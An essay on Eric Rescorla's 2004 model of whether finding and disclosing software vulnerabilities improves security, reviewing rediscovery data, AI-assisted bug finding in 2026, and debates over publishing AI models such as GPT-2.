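# Rescorla's "Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?" and the Disclosure of Flaws in AI Models

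## Rescorla's argument that finding vulnerabilities may not pay

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla, then a network security engineer at RTFM, Inc., examined whether looking for software flaws makes software safer. He focused on vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to make a program do what its owner forbids. Companies and volunteers put a great deal of effort into finding, publishing and fixing these flaws, but Rescorla found no clear benefit from this work in the public record. Security researchers disputed his result, and some writers on AI have since applied his reasoning to flaws in AI models, such as inputs that bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

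In private disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells only the software's maker, while in public disclosure they tell everyone. People who look for flaws to get them fixed are called white hats, and those who look for flaws to exploit them are called black hats. In the 1990s, many white hats lost patience with makers who didn't act on their reports, and began posting flaws on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them. A milder practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public later, usually once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) uses the older name, "responsible disclosure", and gives the best-known deadline of the time, the 45 days allowed by the coordination center CERT/CC. Ozment points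 out that both camps assumed an attacker would probably find the flaw anyway, an assumption that Rescorla questioned.

Rescorla made this argument at the third Workshop on Economics and Information Security, held at the University of Minnesota on 13 and 14 May 2004. The economics of information security was a young field that treated security failures as problems of cost and incentive as much as of engineering. Odlyzko, in the *Call for Papers* (2003), had asked how much people should spend on securing their computers and how they would know when they had reached their goals. Nobody had used data to study those questions for bug-finding.

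The usual case for looking for bugs rests on two claims. The first is that it is better for a white hat to find a flaw than a black hat, because the flaw is then fixed before attacks begin. The second is that each flaw found and fixed leaves one fewer for black hats to find, so the software improves over time. People also say that public embarrassment pushes software makers to write better code, but Rescorla knew of no good data on this and left it out of his analysis. He accepted the first claim, though he noted a drawback, and tried to measure the second.

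### Two life cycles

Earlier work, including *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000), had described the life of a vulnerability as a series of states. Rescorla used a similar scheme: the maker ships the flaw, someone discovers it, a few people may exploit it privately, someone discloses it, attackers exploit it widely, and the maker releases a fix. He assumed the fix comes out on the day of disclosure, which was common practice by then.

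In white hat discovery, a researcher finds the flaw and tells the maker, who publishes an advisory with a patch. Attacks start only after the announcement, which alerts every black hat to a flaw that many machines still have. The attack rate climbs as knowledge and ready-made tools spread, then falls as owners patch or attackers move on. Rescorla had studied patching the year before and found that large numbers of machines stayed open to attack months after a fix was available.

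In black hat discovery, the finder exploits the flaw and perhaps shares it with associates. This continues until a defender notices, most likely because an attacker has broken into a machine whose operator was paying attention. That operator tells the maker, and the remaining steps are the same as in white hat discovery.

The two histories differ by one phase, the period when only a few attackers know the flaw. If C_priv is the cost of attacks during that period and C_pub is the cost of attacks after the flaw is public, the total cost is C_pub when a white hat finds the flaw and C_priv + C_pub when a black hat does. Rescorla thought this overstated the gap, since owners patch faster when they know that attacks are under way, and some of the people who attack after disclosure were already attacking before it. He kept the overstatement because it favored disclosure, and he chose assumptions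 that way throughout the paper.

### The decision to disclose

Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw in a widely used program, and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it causes a certain harm, C_pub. The harm from keeping quiet depends on whether someone else finds the flaw independently, which happens with probability p_r, the rediscovery probability. Rescorla assumed that the second finder would always be a black hat, though it might be another white hat, so the assumption again makes silence look worse than it is.

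| | Nobody else finds the flaw (probability 1 − p_r) | A black hat finds it (probability p_r) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | C_pub | C_pub |
| Keep quiet | 0 | C_priv + C_pub |

The argument depends on a point that Rescorla (2004) made a month after the workshop, in a mailing-list thread with the paper's title. If a white hat finds a bug and tells no one, the bug causes no intrusions until black hats find it themselves or some white hat publishes it.

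The expected cost of silence is p_r(C_priv + C_pub). Disclosure therefore reduces expected harm only if

p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Dividing through gives p_r > 1/(1 + k), where k is the ratio of C_priv to C_pub. If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, p_r must exceed 1/1.25, or 0.8. Even if the two do equal damage, rediscovery must be more likely than not. This condition is demanding, and k was probably small, because private attackers are only a subset of all attackers and a secret they use heavily tends to get out. They may choose more valuable targets, but valuable machines also take days or weeks to patch, so the other black hats have time to attack them too.

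The table leaves out the case where black hats are already using the flaw, in which disclosure brings an immediate benefit as well as harm. A finder usually cannot tell whether this is happening. Rescorla argued that if rediscovery is rare, prior discovery is rare too, so without evidence of attacks "we should behave as if we are the first discoverers".

### From the finding rate to the chance of rediscovery

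Nobody can directly observe p_r, the probability that someone else will rediscover a flaw, when people keep their finds secret. Rescorla estimated it from depletion, the fall in the number of flaws left to find. He looked at single releases, such as FreeBSD 4.7, because each ships with a fixed number of flaws. If that number is small, each discovery removes a noticeable share and new finds come more slowly. If finds keep coming at the same pace for years, the number must be so large that two people will rarely find the same flaw.

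To get from one quantity to the other, Rescorla assumed that any remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. He admitted that this assumption, unlike almost all his other simplifications, counts against disclosure. If people found flaws in a fixed order, another researcher would soon find whatever one kept quiet. He defended the assumption by arguing that different researchers probe different parts of a program. When a draft circulated on Bugtraq in January 2004, Cramer (2004) objected on the list that discoveries cluster, because once the community learns of a new kind of flaw, everyone looks for it, in old software too. Rescorla responded in the workshop version that he had too little data to analyze each kind separately, though the overall mix had looked steady from 2001 to 2003.

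Rescorla also conceded that, since people do sometimes rediscover flaws, some are probably obvious and turn up repeatedly, while many others are hardly ever found. This matters more than he allowed, because the flaws that white hats find will tend to be the obvious ones, which are more likely than average to be rediscovered. An estimate of p_r based on the size of the whole stock would therefore be too low for the flaws that someone has to decide about.

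For the statistics he borrowed the Goel-Okumoto model from reliability engineering. In it the finding rate is proportional to the number of flaws still undiscovered, and so decays exponentially:

rate = (N/θ)e^(−t/θ).

Here N is the total number of flaws and θ is a time constant equal to the average wait before someone finds a given flaw. The chance that somebody finds a particular flaw within a period Δt is 1 − e^(−Δt/θ), whatever the flaw's age. When θ is large, the supply of flaws shrinks slowly and rediscovery is rare. With no decay, θ is infinite and p_r is zero.

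### What the vulnerability records showed

The data came from ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and later renamed the National Vulnerability Database. Rescorla took the edition of 19 May 2003 and kept the programs that had at least 20 listed flaws and whose release dates he could find. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest affected version. After he removed entries with missing or impossible dates, 1,391 vulnerabilities remained.

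He first followed four operating systems from their release, counting the flaws found in each quarter and fitting a straight line to the counts.

| Release | Date | Flaws | Change in finding rate per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

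None of the slopes was significant. The exponential model did no better, and the fitting procedure failed for Windows NT. A trend test showed improvement only at the very end of each series, where the records are least complete.

Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline, with a p-value below 0.01 on both fits. The 2000 group was borderline. Its straight-line fit had a p-value of 0.057, which dropped to 0.045 when he filled in missing version numbers by hand. He took results that appear or disappear with small changes in the data as a sign of artifacts.

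The tests showed no clear trend, but they could not tell a slow decline from none. Seven of the eight slopes in the two analyses point downward. This proves little, because the analyses include many of the same vulnerabilities and the closing of the records in 2003 artificially lowers the later groups. Still, slow depletion would look much like this with only a few dozen vulnerabilities per program.

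Accounting for testing effort is a harder problem. Ozment notes that reliability models need time measured in units of testing effort, and ICAT has only calendar dates. The rate of discovery could stay steady because the same number of people are searching a very large stock of flaws, or because more people are searching as the stock shrinks. Rescorla recognized this problem but could not correct for it, because his only measure of effort was the number of flaws found. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) later found a decline in the rate of discovery in one operating system, OpenBSD, using better dates.

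Finally, Rescorla pooled all 1,391 flaws by their age at discovery. Pooling exaggerates depletion, since a program released in 2000 cannot have contributed a ten-year-old flaw by 2003, and he used it as the most favorable case for bug-finding. The number of flaws found does fall with age in the pooled data, and an exponential fit gives a time constant of 48.6 months and an estimated total of 1,521 flaws. When he kept only the flaws that ICAT ranked as severe, the time constant rose to 53.6 months, so severe flaws were not running out any faster.

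The paper gives inconsistent figures for the corresponding half-life, the time in which people find half the flaws. It is about two and a half years in the discussion of depletion and at the end of the paper, but three and a half in the section on costs. The half-life of an exponential is θ times the natural logarithm of 2, which here is 33.7 months, or 2.8 years. Rescorla also fitted a Weibull curve, which is more flexible and allows for an initial rise, and its parameters imply a half-life of about 2.3 years. Two and a half years is therefore a reasonable round figure, while three and a half matches neither fit. The later calculations use θ directly, so the inconsistency doesn't affect them.

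Under the exponential fit, a flaw that its finder keeps secret has a 22 percent chance of being rediscovered within a year. That chance would take six and a half years to reach the 80 percent used in the worked example.

### Discounting later attacks

But if the stock of flaws does run down, someone eventually finds every one. Over a long enough time p_r is therefore 1, and the inequality favors disclosure if there is any private exploitation at all. Rescorla replied that delay has value because most people would rather suffer a given loss later than now. Economists express this preference as a discount rate, and he used a range of 3 to 12 percent a year.

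With a discount rate of r per month, a loss t months away counts for e^(−rt) of its size. Weighting that by the chance that rediscovery comes at time t, and adding up over all t, gives the present cost of silence:

(C_priv + C_pub)/(1 + rθ).

At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, r is about 0.0025 and rθ about 0.12, so silence costs 0.89 times what black hat discovery would cost today. At 12 percent, the fraction is 0.66. Disclosure costs C_pub now, so it costs less than silence only if C_priv divided by C_pub exceeds rθ. Private exploitation must therefore add at least 12 percent to the cost of public exploitation at the low discount rate, or 52 percent at the high one. Under the Weibull curve, these thresholds fall to roughly 6 to 9 percent and 27 to 39 percent, depending on the flaw's age.

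In the earlier example, private exploitation did a quarter as much harm as public exploitation. That ratio is high enough to make finding flaws worthwhile at 3 percent but, on the exponential fit, not at 12. The answer therefore depends on a ratio nobody had measured. Rescorla thought even 10 percent unlikely, because heavy private use of a flaw reveals it and because slow patching makes the public phase long and harmful. Both reasons are sensible, but his one figure for how long such secrets last, an average of about a month, came from a post on a mailing list. He also assumed that an attack in five years does as much harm as one today, which is wrong for any program whose use is growing or shrinking.

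The time constant matters as much as the ratio, but published accounts of Rescorla's results differ. *IEEE Security & Privacy* printed a six-page version early the next year, and its abstract repeats the claim that the data "does not show a clear improvement in software quality" (Rescorla 2005). But Ozment and Schechter report that he found a significant decline for Red Hat 6.2 and half-lives from 10 months to three and a half years. Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2005), also report a significant fit for Red Hat 6.2. The workshop version instead covers Red Hat 7.0, for which it finds no trend, and it gives no half-life of 10 months. Rescorla most likely revised the analysis. His broad finding survives, since the other three systems still show no significant decline. With a 10-month half-life, however, private exploitation would need to add much less,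 only about 4 percent at the low discount rate and 15 percent at the high one.

### The conclusion and its exceptions

Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show a gain in security large enough to justify the effort. He also wrote that there was not enough evidence to say definitively that finding vulnerabilities is a bad idea. The paper's stronger claim, that disclosure always does harm, holds only if there is no depletion of vulnerabilities at all, which he called unrealistic. He shifted the burden of proof onto those who favor finding bugs. The work takes up skilled people who could do other security work, and after years of it he expected to see some result.

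*Economics of Information Security*, Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier's introduction to the journal issue, puts Rescorla's position more strongly than he did. It has him advising people to avoid disclosure and "minimize patching" unless the flaws that different people find are significantly correlated. In the workshop text, he recommends nearly the opposite about patches, which he wanted installed faster, automatically if possible. He also wanted to shift some effort from finding flaws to recovering from them, and to keep better records so that someone could settle the question in five years or so.

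Faster patching lowers C_pub, which lowers the p_r needed to justify disclosure. In the earlier example, C_priv is a quarter of C_pub. If automatic updates halve C_pub and leave C_priv unchanged, the ratio rises to a half and the required p_r drops from 0.8 to 0.67. Anything that helps attackers turn an announcement into a working attack more quickly, such as the fast-spreading worms Rescorla had in mind, raises C_pub and the required p_r.

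If a fix didn't reveal the flaw, the calculation would change completely, because the maker could remove the flaw without setting off the public phase. Rescorla thought this possible for closed-source products, whose makers can include repairs in a routine service release, whereas anyone can read a change to open-source software. But he was unsure even about closed-source products, because of persistent rumors that black hats reverse-engineered patches to find out what they repaired.

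He also limited the argument to the routine work of publishing more instances of well-known kinds of flaws. He wrote that it might well be worthwhile to research new classes of vulnerability, defenses, and ways to find flaws automatically.

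## Replies from software security and the evidence since

Most of Rescorla's critics disputed his estimate of p_r, the probability of rediscovery. In June 2004, on a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that keeping quiet about bugs was safe only if the bugs one person found were uncorrelated with those other people were likely to find. Simon's experience strongly suggested that they were correlated.

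The next year, Ozment listed several good reasons to expect a correlation. Researchers use similar tools, and the part of a product that matters for security may be small. News of a new target also leads many people to look for flaws in the same place, as does news of new kinds of flaw, which Cramer had mentioned. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries. All of these factors raise p_r.

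Rescorla replied that nobody had studied rediscovery enough. But serious and fairly obvious bugs often went unreported for years, which he took as a sign that people search fairly independently. The inference is weak, because a flaw can stay hidden for years until a new tool or idea spreads and several people find it at once. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other in 2014.

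Arnold Reinhold raised a different worry on the same list, that organized criminals and hostile governments were probably stockpiling flaws for later use. Rescorla rightly answered that fixing bugs helps against them only if white hats find the same bugs that black hats do, "precisely what is at issue". But stockpiling also affects C_priv, the cost of private exploitation, because someone who saves a flaw for a few valuable targets may keep it secret for much longer than the month or so that Rescorla assumed.

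Birger Tödtmann thought Rescorla had also underestimated C_priv, the cost of private exploitation, by assuming private attackers were a small group working by hand. A worm that used an undisclosed flaw could do more damage than the worms of the time, because defenders would have neither a fix nor a workaround. If such a worm did twice the harm of ordinary public exploitation, the p_r needed to justify disclosure would fall from 0.8 in Rescorla's example to 0.33. But the two worms Tödtmann named, Code Red and Slammer, are poor evidence for this because both used flaws that Microsoft had already patched, so their damage belongs to C_pub, the cost of public exploitation.

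Ariel Waissbein argued that bug reports help researchers develop theory, since they can learn from examples how to eliminate a whole class of flaw. Rescorla accepted this for new classes but not for "the 513th buffer overflow". A buffer overflow is a very common error in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Makers may still learn from a long run of similar bugs which class is worth designing out, but the inequality leaves out that benefit because it deals with one flaw at a time. Waissbein also said he was confident that bugs needed reporting, and Rescorla told him not to be confident without data.

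### Counting duplicate reports

In 2005, Ozment published data on how often people independently find the same flaw. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit more than one person with reporting a flaw, so he checked public advisories and wrote to the finders to see whether they had worked separately. Of 182 flaws with a credited reporter from 2002 to 2004, 14 (7.7 percent) had two or three independent finders. The count probably misses some, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and a second finder had little reason to come forward once a patch was out.

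Ozment thought this disproved the assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore. His figure does rule out a p_r of zero, but it is only a little higher than Rescorla's pooled data would predict. Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch, and Rescorla's exponential fit implies a 6 percent chance of rediscovery in three months.

Herr and colleagues made a much larger count of rediscovered flaws in 2017. They wanted to inform the US government's choice between reporting the flaws it knows about and keeping them for espionage, the same choice Rescorla modeled. Earlier estimates of the rediscovery rate ran from 1 to 9 percent. Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all ranked high or critical, and counted how many at least two parties had reported.

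| Software | Period | Flaws | With duplicates | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures correct a first version from July 2017, which relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. After feedback from reviewers, the three researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and filtered the Firefox ones, which lowered both rates by about three percentage points. They also dropped a thought experiment that applied their rates to the US National Security Agency's stock of flaws. The Android rate is the highest and the hardest to check, because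 a Google employee extracted the data from an internal system. The OpenSSL rate is surely too low, since the library's records list only one finder even for Heartbleed.

The data also bear on Rescorla's assumption that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. If that were true, the share of flaws with one duplicate that also had a second would be about 6 percent for Chrome, 7 percent for Firefox and 12 percent for Android. The actual share was about 20 percent for Chrome and about 30 percent for both Firefox and Android. Unequal patching times explain some of the difference, as do people who report a bug under several names to collect more than one reward. Still, it looks as though a minority of flaws are easy to find and turn up repeatedly. That is evidence that an average p_r for all flaws is too low for the ones white hats find.

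### Why the duplicate rate is not p_r

Even the Android rate of 21.9 percent is far below the 80 percent that Rescorla's example required, which would support him if these rates measured p_r. They instead measure how often two people report the same flaw to its maker before a patch comes out, and p_r differs from that in several ways.

Duplicate reports are counted only until a flaw is patched, but an unreported flaw can be rediscovered for as long as people use the software. This makes the duplicate rate too low as an estimate of rediscovery, and it is lower still because attackers don't report the flaws they find. Two other factors raise the rate, because researchers watch each other's work, so some duplicates aren't independent, and rewards attract people who would not otherwise have looked.

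The second finder in these data is also nearly always a white hat, and Rescorla's inequality treats every second finder as a black hat. If only a fraction b of rediscoverers are black hats, disclosure reduces harm when

p_r(1 + bk) > 1,

where k is still the ratio of C_priv to C_pub. A white hat who rediscovers the flaw will publish it, so the public cost arrives anyway, but without the private attacks before it. With k at a quarter and b at a half, the required p_r rises from 0.8 to 0.89.

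The time limit is the easiest of these problems to correct for. If rediscovery continues at the pace seen in the first few months, as it would in Rescorla's exponential model, each measurement gives a value for the time constant θ, and so a minimum for the harm that private exploitation must add. The table uses Rescorla's assumption that all rediscoverers are black hats.

| Evidence | Rediscovered | θ in months | C_priv needed, as a share of C_pub: discounting at 3% | At 12% |
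|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla's exponential fit | 22% in a year | 49 | 12% | 52% |
| Ozment, Microsoft | 7.7% in about 3 months | 37 | 10% | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 9.5% in 3 months | 30 | 8% | 32% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 20.2% in 3 months | 13 | 3% | 14% |
| RAND, private stockpile | 5.8% in a year | 202 | 51% | 215% |

The figures for Microsoft, Chrome and Android probably overstate the case for disclosure, because people find the easy flaws first and the rest more slowly. Even so, they suggest that a modest amount of private exploitation is enough to justify looking for bugs in heavily searched software.

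The last row comes from a RAND Corporation study, also from 2017, of 207 flaws that a private research group had collected over 14 years. RAND found that outsiders publicly disclosed 5.8 percent of them in a year, and fewer than 1 percent within 90 days. Herr and colleagues disputed such low rates, and pointed out that RAND had kept its data secret and had full dates for only about 127 of the flaws. RAND's sample is closer to what Reinhold's stockpiling attackers would hold. But RAND measured how often the public finds flaws that are already in a stockpile, and a white hat needs to know how often a newly found flaw is already in one. White hats report thousands of flaws a year, so a single stockpile of a few hundred can contain only a small share of them. However, there may be many stockpiles, and nobody except their holders knows how much they overlap.

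### Whether old flaws run out

The other half of Rescorla's case was that finding bugs did not visibly reduce the number left. Ozment also challenged this in his 2005 paper, using 39 flaws in OpenBSD, but he later withdrew the estimate in favor of a larger study with Schechter, which covered seven and a half years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD. They traced each of 140 flaws through the source code to the version that introduced it, which fixed the worst problem with Rescorla's dates.

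Of these flaws, 87 were already in the code when the study began. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, and the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap. According to a growth model, about two thirds of the old flaws had been found by the end. If the number of undiscovered flaws is falling like this, p_r over the life of a program is well above zero, and each fix leaves noticeably fewer flaws for attackers to find.

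But Ozment and Schechter could not measure the effort spent looking for flaws any better than Rescorla could, and reports would also fall if researchers lost interest in OpenBSD's old code. They had chosen OpenBSD because its developers took unusual care over security, so the result may not apply to other software. The decline was also slow. Half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, close to the 2.8-year half-life in Rescorla's pooled data. The two sides disagreed less about the numbers than about whether finding flaws at that pace was worth the effort.

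### When AI does the finding

By 2026, large language models (LLMs) were doing much of the work of finding flaws. That February, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the developers of one system on its findings. Three of the twelve flaws dated from 1998 to 2000. They had gone undetected through two decades of audits and millions of hours of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program random inputs to make it crash. Rescorla had pointed to this kind of persistence in 2004, but it no longer suggests that a flaw is safe to leave alone, because if one group's model can find a 25-year-old bug, another group's might too.

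Open-source maintainers drew that conclusion quickly. Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, during which the finder and the maker keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. In April, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described a flood of AI-assisted reports and asked whether embargoes still made sense for them. Bachmeyer (2026) replied in the same discussion with a version of Simon's old objection, that a model that finds a bug for a white hat will find it for a black hat who asks a similar question. He would treat such flaws as already public, which amounts to setting p_r at one. Tarreau (2026), also in that discussion, was already doing so. He released fixes at once and left unneeded details out of his descriptions of changes, though he thought a determined attacker could work out the flaws by running a small model several times.

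Greg, another participant on the list, disagreed. He argued that dropping embargoes doesn't get fixes in place any sooner and interrupts the people who have to write them. ROI AI had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). This is weak evidence that duplicates are rare, since twelve reports without a duplicate are quite possible even if the true rate is 20 percent.

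Google's Project Zero published a better measurement in October. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two systems that check new code in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, and BigSleep uses an LLM to read each day's changes and write test cases for suspected bugs. From April to September, Fuzzilli produced 316 reports and BigSleep produced 441. Groß then counted only non-duplicate vulnerabilities that had led to a fix, which left 37 for Fuzzilli and 45 for BigSleep.

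The two systems overlapped on 25 percent of specific bugs. Groß considered this an underestimate, presumably because a bug that one system reports may be fixed before the other finds it. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of about 60 percent. If an attacker had a 60 percent chance of finding a bug that a white hat had found, disclosure would be worthwhile once private exploitation did two thirds as much harm as public exploitation. At 25 percent, private exploitation would have to do three times as much harm as public exploitation.

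Neither figure is p_r, because both systems belong to the same defender and search very differently. An attacker using an LLM would probably overlap more with BigSleep than a fuzzer does. V8 is also a favorable case for bug-finding because both systems look at newly added code, and a flaw that its maker fixes before release has a C_pub close to zero. Disclosure is then worthwhile at almost any p_r, which is a good reason to run these tools before shipping.

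Keeping the best models away from attackers might lower p_r, and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview partly for this reason. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review of the skeptics' arguments, cites work by the firm AISLE in which cheaper models found the same bugs. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) expected openly available models to catch up within one to three months. Rescorla now works on AI security at Google, according to his website, but he appears to have published nothing on how AI bug-finding affects his argument. His 2004 paper did exempt research into automatic ways of finding flaws.

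### Slow fixes and fast attacks

Finding a flaw reduces the stock of flaws only if someone fixes it. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program that uses Mythos to find flaws in widely used software, is finding many in code that people already run, and maintainers were struggling with the deluge of reports that Stanley described. William Woodruff, whom Valsorda quotes, assesses well over a dozen reports a week. Many describe real defects whose effect on users is unclear, and Woodruff has moved away from coordinated disclosure because of the volume.

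Rescorla assumed that a fix arrives on the day of disclosure, but a private report that joins a long queue changes little at first. Until the fix arrives, users are as exposed to rediscovery as if the finder had said nothing, and p_r is higher than it was in 2004. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, says the bottleneck is working out which reports are real. He suspects that attackers have the same problem, which would keep p_r lower than one would estimate from the models' raw output.

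Attackers also ignore most flaws. Public records gained about 48,000 flaws in 2025, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. This lowers the average C_pub, since most disclosures lead to no known attack, but it also lowers the average C_priv, so it is weak evidence about k. If attackers leave most flaws alone mainly for lack of time, AI that writes exploits for them will raise C_pub again.

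Attackers move quickly on the flaws they do want. In May, Drupal, a system for running websites, released a patch for a critical flaw. By 21 May, the security firm Imperva had counted more than 15,000 attack attempts on almost 6,000 sites, according to GRC. However, another monitoring group could still see only about 670 unpatched installations. This case involved both faster attacks, which raise C_pub, and faster patching, which lowers it.

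AI has also made it harder to keep a flaw partly secret. In September, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quoted Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. He found that his own AI agents could work out an exploit from a rough idea of the bug, before the public patch was available. In October, Willison (2026) reported that exploits for two serious flaws in the programming language PHP were circulating the night before the official fix, after a leak from the coordinated disclosure process.

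A leaked hint starts the public phase before there is a patch, which raises C_pub in the inequality. It also undermines Rescorla's exception for fixes that don't reveal the flaw. Tarreau's practice of leaving out details relies on that exception, and it will gain less time if a hint is enough to find the flaw.

### Whether there are few enough bugs to finish

All of this depends on whether bugs are sparse or dense relative to the searches people make. If they are dense, defenders and attackers each find a small part of a huge stock and rarely find the same bugs, so fixing what defenders find takes little away from attackers. If they are sparse, defenders can find nearly all of them and leave attackers very little. Rescorla's argument requires bugs to be dense, but cheap AI searches might let defenders find nearly all of them.

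ISRG, the nonprofit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, argues that a program has a finite number of flaws and each fix removes one, although later changes can add more. It expected Firefox to have drastically fewer flaws at the end of 2026 than in January. Avery Pennarun, whom Valsorda quotes, likewise thinks the only stable outcome is for software makers to release fewer vulnerabilities, after which finding them will be hard again. Valsorda replies that the present flood of discoveries will last at least as long as models keep improving.

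Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, doubts that anyone could tell when the supply of bugs had run out. He borrows a comparison with fishing in a murky lake, where catching nothing may mean there are no fish or that you brought the wrong pole. Mythos found a single low-severity bug in the file-transfer program cURL, which could mean that few bugs remain or that Mythos missed the others. Saxe also thinks the code alone doesn't reveal some flaws. If a hospital's rules let only certain doctors see a record and the program shows it to a nurse, no model can spot the mistake without knowing the rules.

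Saxe is probably right that nobody can certify a program as free of flaws, but defenders can gain an advantage by removing just the flaws that attackers' tools can find. If widely available models can find a flaw, p_r is high, and fixing it denies attackers something they could use. For flaws those models can't find, p_r is still low and Rescorla's original reasoning still applies until a better model can find them.

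The hardest cases are programs that nobody maintains. ISRG expects most projects to lack the means or motivation to use LLMs on their own code. Attackers can still search that code, so p_r rises there too. But when nobody maintains a program, publishing a flaw doesn't lead to a patch, and C_pub continues for as long as people run the program.

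## Two views on publishing flaws in AI models

Rescorla's paper seems to have had little direct influence on the debate about flaws in AI models. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which makes the best-known case for restraint, doesn't cite it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argue for more openness and don't cite it either. All of these researchers take up questions that Rescorla raised, but they arrived at them in other ways.

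Two papers from 2026 cite him, though both are about ordinary software. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, use his result to support the view that the supply of vulnerabilities never runs out. They describe his data as discovery rates for the web servers Apache and IIS, but the program-by-program analysis in the workshop paper covered four operating systems. Their own proof is a program that writes five new flaws every time it runs, which has little bearing on Rescorla's question of whether a fixed release runs out of flaws.

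In *After Cheap Discovery*, which is about AI that finds software bugs, Sistany (2026) takes from Rescorla the points that removing a bug changes little if bugs are dense, and that finding one is worth less if someone else would have found it anyway. The second point is nearly the reverse of Rescorla's argument, in which likely rediscovery is the main reason to disclose.

### The case for restraint

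Shevlane and Dafoe drew on work from law and international security. The legal scholar Peter Swire had asked when disclosure improves security. Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel had asked when governments should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. Their answer depended on whether attackers already had the information and whether publishing it would help the government fix the weaknesses. This is close to Rescorla's reasoning.

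Shevlane and Dafoe study the offense-defense balance of knowledge, meaning whether publishing it helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only security and set aside other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

Shevlane and Dafoe start with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. This resembles p_r, the rediscovery probability, but leaves out the chance that another white hat will publish the flaw. Researchers often defend publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude that argument and want researchers to choose the policy they would like the whole field to follow.

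The next factor is whether attackers can use the knowledge. Publication most helps people who can apply an idea but couldn't have discovered it, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Which attackers benefit therefore depends on what a researcher publishes. An insight mainly helps skilled attackers, working code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train their own. Rescorla's inequality doesn't account for these differences because it treats disclosure as all or nothing.

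For disclosure to help defenders, a defense has to exist and spread. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Software flaws are usually easier to fix. A maker can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw and reaches many users automatically. Rescorla was less optimistic about how quickly owners install patches.

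Shevlane and Dafoe's main example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It called this staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and published the full model that November.

OpenAI's critics also borrowed ideas from software security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could prepare defenses. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When he released his own team's model, he said their danger was a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of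 them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

But delaying disclosure of a software flaw gives the maker time to write a patch, and nobody could patch the weakness that GPT-2 exposed. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. The attack worked because people recognize each other by voice, a useful habit that would be hard to give up.

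Automatic detection of AI-generated material is of limited help. The Grover team found that when they removed the articles their detector could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing them. Detecting fake voices might also require monitoring private calls.

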